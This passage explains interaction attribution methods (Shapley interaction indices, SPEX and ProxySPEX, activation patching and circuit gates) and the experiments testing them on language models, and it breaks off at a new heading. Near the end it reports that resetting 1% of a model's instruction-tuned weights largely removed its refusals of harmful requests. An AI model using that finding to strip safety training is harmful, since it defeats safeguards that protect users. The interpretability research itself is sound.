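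This theorem also shows why every cap leaves an ambiguity. For any value function, there is a second value function whose dividends are the first one's scores up to order $k$. The second has no interactions above order $k$, so its scores equal its dividends, and the index returns the same list for both functions. An analyst can test whether the cap was too low by raising it. With a cap of three, the scores for the product become 1 for the triple and 0 for each pair, while the scores for the average of pair products do not change.

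### The cost of a longer list

With $n$ inputs, the number of groups of size $d$ grows roughly as $n^d$. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Computing the scores is harder still, because even for pairs, the exact set-based formulas use all $2^n$ masks. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 examples. They estimated that a rough approximation of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours with 500 inputs. Integrated Hessians scaled better because graphics processors can compute the second derivatives in parallel.

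To save time on long texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues use Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words, then score interactions only among those. Because the selection relies on single-input scores, it has the same limitations they do. On XOR at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, it could discard both inputs before any pair is scored.

Noise also makes interactions hard to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover a checkerboard, the continuous version of parity, from estimated averages. With up to a million samples per average, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way one reliably, not measure it. Small samples produced lower-order effects that the function does not have. The seven-way interaction is hard to measure because its Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts 128 estimated outputs. If their errors are independent and equally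 large, the coefficient's error is about 11 times that of one output.

Even exact scores have to be readable. Without a cap on group size, there are $2^n$ dividends, as many as the entries in the table of masked outputs they came from, so the complete list is the same table in another notation. Jessica Hullman reports on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog that von Luxburg made this point about her own result in a talk. The guarantee covers models simple enough to need little explanation, and for a deep network with many inputs, a standard SHAP score averages over billions of terms.

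A model with many interactions can still be easy to explain. Parity, for example, takes one sentence to state. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average order of the interactions in four kinds of classifier on four small data sets. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by copying the labels of the most similar known cases, had interactions of very high order and was often less accurate than a model with no interactions. Yet anyone can understand its decisions by looking at the neighbours.

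### ANDs or parities

The length of the list also depends on the terms in which one writes it. Dividends describe a value function as a sum of ANDs, because each one counts only when its whole group is present. The Fourier expansion describes the same numbers as a sum of parities. Here are both for two on/off inputs, with "off" as the reference, both inputs on, and a kept input counting as +1 in the parities:

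| Rule | Terms as ANDs: constant, each input, pair | Terms as parities: constant, each input, pair |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| XOR | 0, 1, −2 | 1/2, 0, −1/2 |

Whether an input to XOR has an effect of its own depends on how the rule is described. It has one when XOR is described in terms of ANDs, because turning the input on while the other is off changes the output by 1. It has none in the parity form, which averages over both states of the other input. For AND, each input has its own effect in the parity form but not in the description that uses ANDs. The two descriptions are consistent because each reproduces all four masked outputs.

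The two descriptions agree about the largest interactions. Rewriting each on/off input in terms of +1 and −1 never creates a larger group, and a group $S$ that is not part of any larger one keeps its coefficient up to a factor of $2^{|S|}$. A claim about the highest order of interaction in a model therefore holds under either description, but a claim that an input has "no main effect" needs to specify the description. It also needs to specify the reference used for masked inputs. When the analyst averages masked inputs over +1 and −1, the dividends are the Fourier terms, and Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of splitting a function into group effects corresponds to some value function.

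Whether a rule has a short explanation can depend on whether it is written in terms of ANDs or parities. The AND of 20 inputs takes one term when written with ANDs but over a million with parities, and the reverse is true for the hallway light with 20 switches.

### Scoring one input's effect on another's score

Integrated Hessians is the second step of a process that can continue. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* treats Integrated Gradients as an operator $A_i$, which turns a model into a new function, the score of input $i$ at every point. Applying two operators gives $A_iA_jf$, the Integrated Hessians entry, and applying three gives scores for triples. The order of application does not matter, and summing over the last index recovers the scores one level down:

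$$\sum_{j}A_iA_jf=A_if .$$

In a test with eight inputs, the method recovered the pairs and triples in a known function from a model fitted to 500 noisy samples.

The leakage seen on XOR still occurs at higher orders. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero reference, each application of an operator divides the product by three, so all 27 third-order entries equal 1/27. Only six of them involve three different inputs, so those six account for only 2/9 of a pure three-way interaction. The other 7/9 is in entries that repeat an input, such as $A_1A_1A_2f$.

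The leakage occurs because the second step varies input $i$ along with the others while explaining $i$'s score. Daniel Lundstrom and Meisam Razaviyayn's *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) avoids this by holding $i$ at its actual value. Its index, Sum of Powers, is a gradient-based counterpart of Shapley–Taylor. For XOR, it gives each input a score of 1 and the pair a score of −2.

Baniecki and colleagues extend the idea to any attribution method that works on masked inputs. Let $\phi_i(T)$ be the score of input $i$ when the analyst keeps only the inputs in $T$. The meta-attribution from $j$ to $i$ is the Shapley value of $j$ in a game among the inputs other than $i$, whose payoff is $i$'s score:

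$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|S|}}\Big[\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})\Big].$$

The individual effect of input $i$, written $\varphi_{i\to i}$, is its score when all other inputs are masked. This effect plus the other inputs' effects on $i$'s score equals $i$'s ordinary score. For example, on XOR with both inputs on, the location scores 1 with the notice masked and 0 with the notice present, so the notice's effect on the location's score is −1.

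The scores in the two directions can differ. For $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ with both inputs at 1 and a zero reference, meta-attributions based on Integrated Gradients assign 1/3 of the joint term to the effect of $x_2$ on $x_1$'s score and 2/3 to the reverse effect, because $x_2$ is squared. With Shapley values, each direction gets 1/2. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two Shapley-based scores always add up to the order-two Shapley–Taylor score. The Shapley-based version therefore has the same order cap, and gives 1/6 in every direction for both the three-way product and the average of pair products.

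The experiments used eight versions of Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The underlying scores came from AttnLRP, which traces a model's output back through its attention layers to the tokens of the prompt. Each of the 21 prompts contained two to four pairs of tokens that people had marked as belonging together. In a question about whether a recipe suits a vegan guest, "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" had the highest single-token scores, and the meta-attributions added the pairs "is" with "vegan" and "honey" with "butter". In a radiology report, "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". Other strong pairs included "not" with "bad" and "false" with "positive". Repeated words sometimes had negative interactions, which suggests redundancy. Model size did not significantly affect how well the method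 recovered the marked pairs.

These results are plausible but weak evidence about the models' reasoning. The marked pairs record what people expect to interact, and some of the pairs the method found, such as "class" with "ify", are two halves of one word. The baseline ranked each pair by the absolute value of the sum of its two single-token scores, so it did badly whenever the scores had opposite signs. Baniecki and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They combined four photographs into a grid and checked whether each object's name interacted with the right photograph. When the text contained all four names, attention maps placed 25% of their weight correctly, which is the chance level, and the corresponding meta-attributions placed 90%. The researchers describe their language-model analysis as a qualitative showcase and say a rigorous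 comparison would need faithfulness tests, such as inserting and deleting pairs of tokens and measuring the change in the output.

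## Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs to a language model

A prompt of 100 words contains more than 79 million groups of up to five words, far too many for an interaction index to score one by one. SPEX, the Spectral Explainer of Kang and colleagues, and its faster successor ProxySPEX both assume that only a few groups matter much and search for them among the Fourier coefficients of the model's outputs on masked prompts. They use parities instead of ANDs because small errors in the outputs stay small in the Fourier coefficients, while the sums that produce AND terms amplify them. An earlier algorithm that searched for ANDs failed in practice for this reason.

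### How SPEX finds a group of words

SPEX replaces masked words with a fixed placeholder, so it works with the Fourier coefficients $F(S)$ for fixed replacements. The model's output on a mask is the sum of these coefficients, with the sign of $F(S)$ reversed when the mask keeps an odd number of the words in $S$. To find the large coefficients, SPEX gives every word a random $b$-bit label, then runs the model on $2^b$ masks, one for each $b$-bit pattern. Each mask keeps the words whose labels share an odd number of 1s with the pattern.

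These few masks can't tell all groups apart. Combine the labels of a group's members by XOR, so that a position in the result is 1 if an odd number of the labels have a 1 there. Two groups with the same result change sign together on every mask. A Fourier transform of the $2^b$ outputs therefore returns $2^b$ totals, or bins, each of which adds up the coefficients of all the groups with one combined label:

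$$U(j)=\sum_{S:\ \mathrm{label}(S)=j}F(S).$$

Eight-bit labels give 256 bins. If the model has 100 large coefficients and the labels are random, about two thirds of those coefficients will have no other large coefficient in their bin.

To work out which group a bin contains, SPEX then repeats all the masks with a chosen set of words switched, so that kept words in the set become masked and masked ones become kept. A group's coefficient changes sign if the group has an odd number of words in the set, and otherwise stays the same.

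Take the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which Kang and colleagues use as an example, and suppose that "never", "fails" and "impress" have a joint coefficient of 0.8. Let the labels be 011 for "Her", 100 for "acting", 001 for "never", 010 for "fails", 111 for "to" and 110 for "impress". The labels of the three interacting words combine to 101, so their coefficient falls into bin 101. Seven other groups fall into the same bin, including the pair "Her" and "impress". Suppose that this pair has a coefficient of 0.1 and the other six groups have coefficients of zero. Switching one word at a time gives:

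| Word switched in every mask | Three-word coefficient | Two-word coefficient | Total in bin 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Her | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| acting | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| never | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| fails | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| to | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| impress | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The total turns negative for exactly the three interacting words. The pair changes the size of the total but never its sign. Reversing the signs of the three negative totals and averaging all seven gives an estimate of 0.81, which is closer to the true 0.8 than the unswitched total of 0.9.

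On six words, this procedure takes 56 runs, only 8 fewer than testing all 64 possible masks. On 100 words, switching one word at a time would take 100 rounds. SPEX needs only 40 because it switches sets of words chosen from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code that can also locate a hidden parity. SPEX treats the 40 signs as the code's check bits, sent with a message that arrived as all zeros. The decoder looks for the fewest corrections that would make the message and the check bits agree. The message bits it changes from 0 to 1 correspond to the words in the group.

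Some signs will be wrong if other coefficients in the bin are large. Kang and colleagues prove that the decoder recovers the group $S$ whenever

$$|S|+(\text{number of wrong signs})\le t,$$

and they set $t=5$ in their experiments. The decoder can therefore recover a three-word group despite two wrong signs, but a five-word group only if every sign is right. In practice SPEX also tries reversing the least certain signs, which sometimes rescues a group that the basic decoder would miss.

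Before accepting a group, SPEX checks that the group's combined label matches the bin and that its predicted signs fit the totals closely. SPEX runs the whole procedure with three independent sets of labels. Once it finds a group, it subtracts the group's coefficient from the group's bin in each set, which can leave another group alone in a bin they shared. The search continues until no new groups appear.

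For a text of 93 to 215 words, SPEX uses three sets of labels, 256 masks and 41 rounds (one unswitched and 40 switched), which multiply to 31,488 runs of the model. The number of runs grows slowly with length, reaching 43,008 for texts of 974 to 1,992 words. Since SPEX chooses all the masks in advance, the runs can take place in parallel.

### How ProxySPEX needs fewer runs

Tens of thousands of runs are too many to explain one output of a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. They say SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. The exact number depends on the length of the labels, with six-bit labels needing 7,872 runs and eight-bit labels 31,488.

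ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. XGBoost builds this kind of model, which has hundreds or thousands of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each split in a tree depends on whether a particular word is kept or masked. The trees then stand in for the language model, and their Fourier coefficients can be computed without running it again.

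The computation starts at the leaves, which are constants, and works upwards. Suppose a split on word $i$ has coefficients $F_0$ on the side where the word is masked and $F_1$ on the side where it is kept. The combined coefficients are

$$F(S)=\frac{F_0(S)+F_1(S)}{2},\qquad F(S\cup\{i\})=\frac{F_0(S)-F_1(S)}{2}.$$

Suppose a tree returns 0 if "good" is masked, 1 if "good" is kept without "not", and −1 if both words are kept. The split on "not" gives that word a coefficient of 1. Combining this with the 0 from the branch where "good" is masked gives coefficients of 1/2 for "not" and −1/2 for the pair, which reproduce the tree's output for all four combinations of masked and kept words.

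ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest, usually a few hundred. It can then refit their values to the original outputs. Butler and colleagues tested it with two to eight times $n\log_2 n$ runs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 inputs.

### Predicting the outputs on masked text

Both groups judged the methods by how well the coefficients predicted the model's output on fresh random masks. Kang and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, they explained the sentiment scores that DistilBERT, a small text classifier, gave to 160 film reviews. The other two tasks used Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, on 100 questions each. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the inputs were sentences. DROP questions require operations such as counting or sorting the facts in a paragraph, and the inputs were words.

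The table below shows some of the average R squared values. The "all pairs" column gives results for Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap that weights all masks equally, with each individual input and every pair included.

| Task and length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | too costly |
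| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | too costly |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | too costly |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | too costly |

SPEX predicted the language model's outputs on masked texts better than LIME in every group, but on long texts its score was often only about 0.1 higher. Including all pairs of inputs, where feasible, worked nearly as well as SPEX on two of the tasks and slightly better on HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences. The highest scores, for very short texts, are weak evidence because with up to 14 inputs the planned number of runs exceeds the number of possible masks, which leaves hardly anything to predict.

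Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, the linear regression behind LIME. They used reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs, with CLIP as the model for the photographs. Averaged over these data sets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, depending on the number of runs. As the number of runs increased, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped. With so few runs, SPEX caught up with LASSO only at the upper end of the range of runs. Including the time to fit the trees, ProxySPEX reached a given accuracy about three times faster than SPEX on the sentiment classifier and five times faster on CLIP.

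ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the language model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP, which also trains trees but then estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them to the result. Across 54 data sets, including text and images, ProxySHAP estimated Shapley interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX. The model being explained was itself made of boosted trees in many of the tabular data sets, which may favour a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP was also more accurate than ProxySPEX on other kinds of model.

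The correction is mostly useful for small problems. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$ for interactions of order $k$. For interactions among three words in a 100-word prompt, that means far more than 10,000 runs. An analyst with a few thousand runs on a long prompt has to rely on the trees alone.

### Human-marked sentences and the altered trolley problem

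Interactions can predict masked outputs without making sense to a person. HotpotQA allows a partial check, because annotators marked the sentences that each answer requires. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions for each question and measured what share of their sentences the annotators had marked. SPEX had a higher share than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf of order three at every number of runs. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

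This measure tests which sentences are chosen more than how they are combined. Its formula gives a single marked sentence the same score as a group of all three. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, similarly criticize the annotations for being a flat set, with no record of how the marked parts work together. They add that researchers still find interactions between words or phrases hard to interpret. Yu also co-authored SPEX and ProxySPEX.

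A second test examined a wrong answer by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics, a runaway trolley is heading for five people and the reader can divert it by pulling a lever. Kang and colleagues changed the text so that the trolley is heading away from the people and pulling the lever might strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. They asked the model whether it is true that "you should not pull the lever". The answer should be "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

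SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle, whose wording these four words recall.

Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, tested the two explanations by rewriting the prompt. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym ("tram" or "streetcar", for example) made little difference. When they replaced all four words with synonyms, the model almost stopped making the mistake. This result supports the four-word interaction over SHAP's emphasis on "trolley", and the test used ordinary text without masks. A further test changing only "pulling" and "lever" would strengthen the evidence, since changing those two words might have been enough.

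The same prompt also misled Llama 3.2, which answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 trials. For this model, SPEX found a three-way interaction among the words "you haven't yet" in the last sentence and negative effects from many other words there. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though its warning about stretching is a reason to give the correct answer. Two models can therefore make the same mistake on the same text because of different combinations of words.

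### Measured order, number and nesting of interactions

These methods work only if a model has few large coefficients and each of those involves few words. The experiments provide some evidence for both conditions. Kang and colleagues report that the groups they found mostly had fewer than five members. On average, SPEX used about 150 coefficients for reviews of 32 to 63 words and 82 for reviews of more than 1,000 words. Butler and colleagues found that, for both the sentiment classifier and CLIP, about 200 coefficients predicted masked outputs as well as a much larger set.

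The evidence about order is partly circular, because a decoder with a limit of five is unlikely to find larger groups. The unexplained variance indicates how much SPEX may have missed. It was 7% for reviews of 32 to 63 words, 29% for the longest reviews, and 33% to 52% on DROP. Some of this could come from higher-order interactions, and some from many coefficients too small to detect individually.

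ProxySPEX relies on a third property, which Butler and colleagues call hierarchy. If a group has a large coefficient, so do its subsets. For each of the $k$ largest coefficients, they removed one word at a time from the group and counted how often the smaller group's coefficient was also among the $k$ largest. The average was above 80% for every $k$ they tried. In nearly all cases, they could also build up the group one word at a time with every intermediate group's coefficient among the $k$ largest.

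These figures come from 20 samples from the sentiment and captioning tasks. The models were DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which generates text. The averages also include single words, whose only smaller subset is the empty set. The empty set's coefficient is the average output, which is usually large, so single words nearly always raise the averages. A separate rate for groups of two or more words would show more clearly how strong the hierarchy is.

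Several studies also find that a few interactions dominate in language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions predict a model's outputs on every possible mask with very small errors, though this check is feasible only for short inputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds that the vast majority of interactions are close to zero. Outside language, *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) uses SPEX with 100,000 runs and finds mostly low-order coefficients, again with a maximum order of five.

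There is also a theoretical argument for expecting few interactions, but it depends on assumptions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists two: interactions among very many inputs are negligible, and the average output falls steadily as more inputs are masked. A parity of many inputs violates both, so the argument doesn't rule out parities.

### Testing both methods on a pure parity

Suppose masking any one of five particular words in a 100-word prompt reverses the output, while the other 95 words have no effect. The value function then has a single non-zero coefficient, of order five. This case is easy for SPEX because each set of labels has one bin with a non-zero total and all the signs are correct, so the decoder returns the five words.

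A group of six words exceeds the decoder's limit, so the guarantee no longer applies. Raising the limit to ten would require 76 switched rounds instead of 40, and 59,136 runs in total. A parity of all 100 words is far beyond any practical limit, even though masking one word at a time would show that it is sensitive to every word.

ProxySPEX has no such limit, but its trees are unlikely to find a five-word parity. They choose each split by how much it improves the predictions, and no split helps until a branch has already used four of the five words. If the first four splits are on different words chosen at random, the chance that all four belong to the parity is about one in 784,000. The random masks do contain enough information for other methods to identify the parity. Trees are better suited to the staircase functions that gradient descent learns easily, because splitting on one word makes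 a split on the next word useful.

Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations. They combined ten parities, each over five inputs, with random coefficients and no lower-order terms, and boosted trees fitted the result poorly. When they added coefficients for all the subsets of those ten groups of inputs, boosted trees fitted far better than LASSO, random forests or neural networks.

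The failure is easy to notice if the whole output is a parity, since the R squared on fresh masks will be close to zero. But if a parity accounts for only a fifth of the variance and the trees capture the rest, the R squared will be 0.8. That is good by the standards of the language tasks, so an analyst might stop there. Running SPEX on a few of the same prompts would be a useful check, at least for parities of up to five words.

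The masking method also affects the result. If the analyst averages over random settings of the masked inputs instead of using a placeholder, a five-word parity becomes an AND of those words' mask bits. About 16% of the variance then comes from single inputs, which gives the trees a signal to split on. But each mask now needs many model runs instead of one.

### Whether masked text resembles real text

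Both methods mask about half of the words in a typical run. Only about one in 25,000 random masks of a 100-word text keeps 70 words or more. The R squared values therefore measure how well the coefficients predict a model's response to text with about half the words missing, which is unlike what users write. The coefficients can have a high R squared and still be poor at predicting how the model responds to small edits to the original prompt.

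Masking can also push a model's answers in a particular direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that detects a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out, although the tumour remains visible. They call this missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model gives each answer on masked and unmasked inputs. They also studied the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on medical questions, replacing words with a placeholder.

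Their remedy is a small linear correction to the model's output scores, trained so that predictions on masked inputs agree with those on the originals. It consistently reduced the bias, and on brain scans it also improved the rankings from LIME and SHAP. The correction has a limited effect on interactions because it only recombines the scores for the different answers, so it cannot show which interactions among the words came from the masking.

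Masking could produce some of the hierarchy that ProxySPEX depends on. If a phrase loses its meaning when any one of its words is missing, the output behaves like an AND of the mask bits for those words. The Fourier coefficients of an AND have the same magnitude for every subset of its inputs, which is a perfect hierarchy. A high rate of nested interactions may therefore partly reflect how a model responds to phrases with missing words.

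The objection is weaker when the inputs are whole sentences, as in HotpotQA, because masking some sentences leaves the others intact. The best way to address it is to test an interaction by rewriting the prompt, as in the trolley problem. This takes few runs once SPEX or ProxySPEX has produced a candidate group of words. Rewriting does not help find interactions that disappear under masking, because neither method would include them among its candidates.

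### One prompt at a time, and mostly small models

Each coefficient describes masked versions of one prompt. It doesn't show what the model would do if "never" became "rarely", or whether the same words interact in another text. As with the card payments, a single example may show no interaction even though the rule contains one. For generated answers, the value function measures only how likely the model is to repeat its original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

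An analyst can repeat the procedure on many prompts, but at 2,000 runs per prompt, 500 prompts take a million runs. The results are also hard to compare across prompts, because the inputs are positions in a text and the twentieth word of one prompt has no counterpart in the next.

The main experiments used small models that are now old. DistilBERT dates from 2019, and the Llama models from 2024. The main text of *ProxySPEX* names models with eight billion parameters for HotpotQA and DROP, but its appendix names one with three billion, so even the sizes are not entirely certain. GPT-4o mini, the only commercial language model in these experiments, was tested on a single prompt. The 2026 findings make it more plausible that other language models also have few strong interactions, but they do not show what R squared SPEX would reach on long prompts to current models, or how nested the interactions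 would be. Larger models might combine more words at once, or might depend less on exact wording. The methods need only a numerical score for each output, such as the probability of an answer, so researchers could test these possibilities on any model that provides one.

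## Interactions between components inside language models

The methods so far scored words, pixels and table columns, but they also apply to the parts of a network. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, a feedforward network of thousands of neurons. Researchers can also train a second model to break a layer's activity into features, each of which ideally represents one recognisable thing. If $v(T)$ is the output when only the components in $T$ keep their normal activity, every score and interaction index from the previous sections applies to them, with the same limits.

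### Three ways to test a component

The simplest way to test a component is to set its activity to zero and record how the output changes. A more common test, called activation patching or interchange intervention, uses two texts. The clean text is the one under study, and the corrupted text is a slightly altered version with a different correct answer. The researcher runs the model on the clean text but gives one component the activity it had on the corrupted text. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this noising. In noising, the corrupted text serves as the reference. In denoising, the researcher instead runs the model on the corrupted text and restores one component's clean activity.

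Each swap needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the swaps at once from a gradient. For a component with activity $h$ and an output measure $\ell$, such as the difference between the logits of two answers, the estimate is

$$s_h=(h_{\text{clean}}-h_{\text{corrupted}})\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\Big|_{\text{clean}}.$$

This is a version of gradient times input, and it is accurate only if the gradient at the clean text stays the same all the way to the corrupted text.

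### AND, OR and XOR gates

Suppose two components, A and B, feed into a third. Both are active on the clean text and neither is active on the corrupted text. The table shows what one-at-a-time tests find for four kinds of gate, where an ADDER simply sums its inputs:

| Gate | Output with neither, one, both active | Swapping out one (noising) | Restoring one (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | 0, 1, 2 | falls by 1 | rises by 1 |
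| AND | 0, 0, 1 | falls by 1 | no change |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | no change | rises by 1 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 0 | rises by 1 | rises by 1 |

With an OR gate, swapping out either component alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. An analyst who uses only noising would dismiss both, although swapping out both together removes the whole output. Denoising detects both members of an OR gate but neither member of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that both methods can recover complete ADDER gates, but of the two, only noising can recover complete AND gates and only denoising can recover complete OR gates.

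Attribution patching has the same problem. If the OR gate computes $a+b-ab$ for values between 0 and 1, its slope with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which is zero on the clean text, where $b=1$. A greedy search does slightly better because it removes components one at a time and tests each removal with the earlier ones still removed. Once A is gone, removing B changes the output, so the search keeps B.

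These omissions matter when researchers look for a circuit, the part of a model that performs a particular task. A circuit is faithful if it still does the task when everything else in the model is swapped out, and complete if the model fails the task once the circuit is removed. This sense of "complete" differs from the one used for importance scores, which are complete if they add up to a total. A circuit containing one member of an OR gate can be faithful without being complete, because the other member can still activate the gate after the first is removed. One member of an AND gate is enough for completeness, because removing it disables the gate, but faithfulness requires both.

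Chen and colleagues therefore run both tests. They classify connections detected only by noising as AND, those detected only by denoising as OR, and those detected by both as ADDER. Unless the two tests use matching cut-offs, some ADDER connections are misclassified. They report that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths with different functions that are all necessary.

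The three gate types, AND, OR and ADDER, do not include XOR. Combining them cannot produce XOR unless some effects are negative, because activating a component never lowers the output of any of the three. Both tests change the output of an XOR gate, so the procedure would classify it as an ADDER. The direction of the change would distinguish the two, but circuit searches usually measure only the distance between two outputs, which has no direction.

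In practice, swapping components between a clean and a corrupted text may miss one of the two components in an XOR gate. The two texts are supposed to have different answers, so exactly one component differs between them. If only A is active on the clean text and neither is active on the corrupted one, swapping A changes the answer, but swapping B does nothing because B is inactive in both runs. Yet B determines whether activating A raises or lowers the output. The bank's rule behaved the same way with a fixed reference.

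An interaction between two components can be detected by swapping both together as well as separately. The second difference of the outputs (both swapped, minus each swapped alone, plus neither swapped) is 0 for ADDER, 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. But Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that testing every combination of $n$ components takes $2^n$ runs.

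### Ranking components with a trained mask

Arora and colleagues avoid that problem by learning a score that ranks each component. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ components with the highest scores, partly or fully replaces the activity of the rest with their corrupted activity, and adjusts the scores so that the model still gives its original answer. The method is named after Russian dolls because the set kept for a small $k$ always lies inside the set kept for a larger one.

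Because the budget varies, the method tests each component alongside many different combinations of other components. A member of an OR gate has no effect while its partner is present, but it matters in the steps where the partner is swapped out. Integrated Gradients has a similar advantage over a single gradient. Along the line from the corrupted to the clean activity, it gives each member of an OR gate or an AND gate a score of 1/2, so it finds both gates without distinguishing them. It gives both members of an XOR gate a score of 0. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of training their method with plain gradient descent gives, on average, a centred and reweighted version of Integrated Gradients.

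Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark tests circuits in four language models on tasks that include addition, subtraction and multiple-choice questions. The score is an average, over circuits of different sizes, of how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when everything outside the circuit is swapped. It can exceed 1 because this preference may be stronger with the circuit alone than in the full model. The score also rewards large circuits more than small ones. On a second measure that emphasises small circuits, Integrated Gradients did about as well as Matryoshka attribution or slightly better in some settings.

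The weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka attribution mainly about MLP blocks, and much less about attention heads. This is probably because the gradient at one point poorly predicts the effect of swapping a block's entire output when that effect passes through further nonlinear functions. Swapping components one at a time gave rankings close to those of Matryoshka attribution, which is some evidence that hidden backup paths did not dominate these tasks, at least among whole heads and blocks.

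A ranking still gives each component only one number, so the sets it selects are nested, meaning each contains all the smaller ones. The best sets may not be nested. Suppose the output is $C+3AB$. The best single component to keep is C, but the best pair is A and B, and no ranking can select both. Other mask-training methods, which choose a separate set for each size, also found nearly nested sets on the benchmark, so requiring nested sets may have done little harm there. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to their scores, which are neither complete nor linear and come from training that optimises the task directly. They are right about the theorem, but the ranking still doesn't show which gate connects two components.

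A well-chosen set of weights can be useful even when we don't know how they work together. Arora and colleagues ranked the weights that changed when Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Returning 1% of the weights to their earlier values raised the score for answering harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. The experiment identifies weights that together produce refusals but does not show how.

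### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues measured interactions between attention heads directly in Llama 3.1 8B using ProxySPEX, which fits boosted trees to a model's outputs under masking. The value function was the model's accuracy on multiple-choice US history questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, with the masked heads' outputs set to zero. They studied the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three layers as separate groups, each with 96 heads.

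Butler and colleagues first used the results to choose which heads to keep when pruning the model to several levels of sparsity. The heads selected with ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than those selected with a linear fit or the best of 5,000 random selections. The interactions therefore contained information absent from single-head scores. They then divided the squared Fourier coefficients into single-head effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. The share due to interactions, especially those within a layer, was markedly larger in the deeper layers.

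Heads in the same layer run in parallel and do not feed into one another, so an interaction between them has to arise later, possibly in the scoring. An answer counts as correct only if it has the highest logit, and this threshold creates interactions even between heads whose effects on the logits add up. Near the end of the model, little computation remains between the heads and the threshold. Repeating the experiment with logits in place of accuracy would show how much of the increase comes from the network itself. The result also covers only one subject and one model, and boosted trees would probably miss a pure parity among heads, as they do among words.

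### Interactions between learned features

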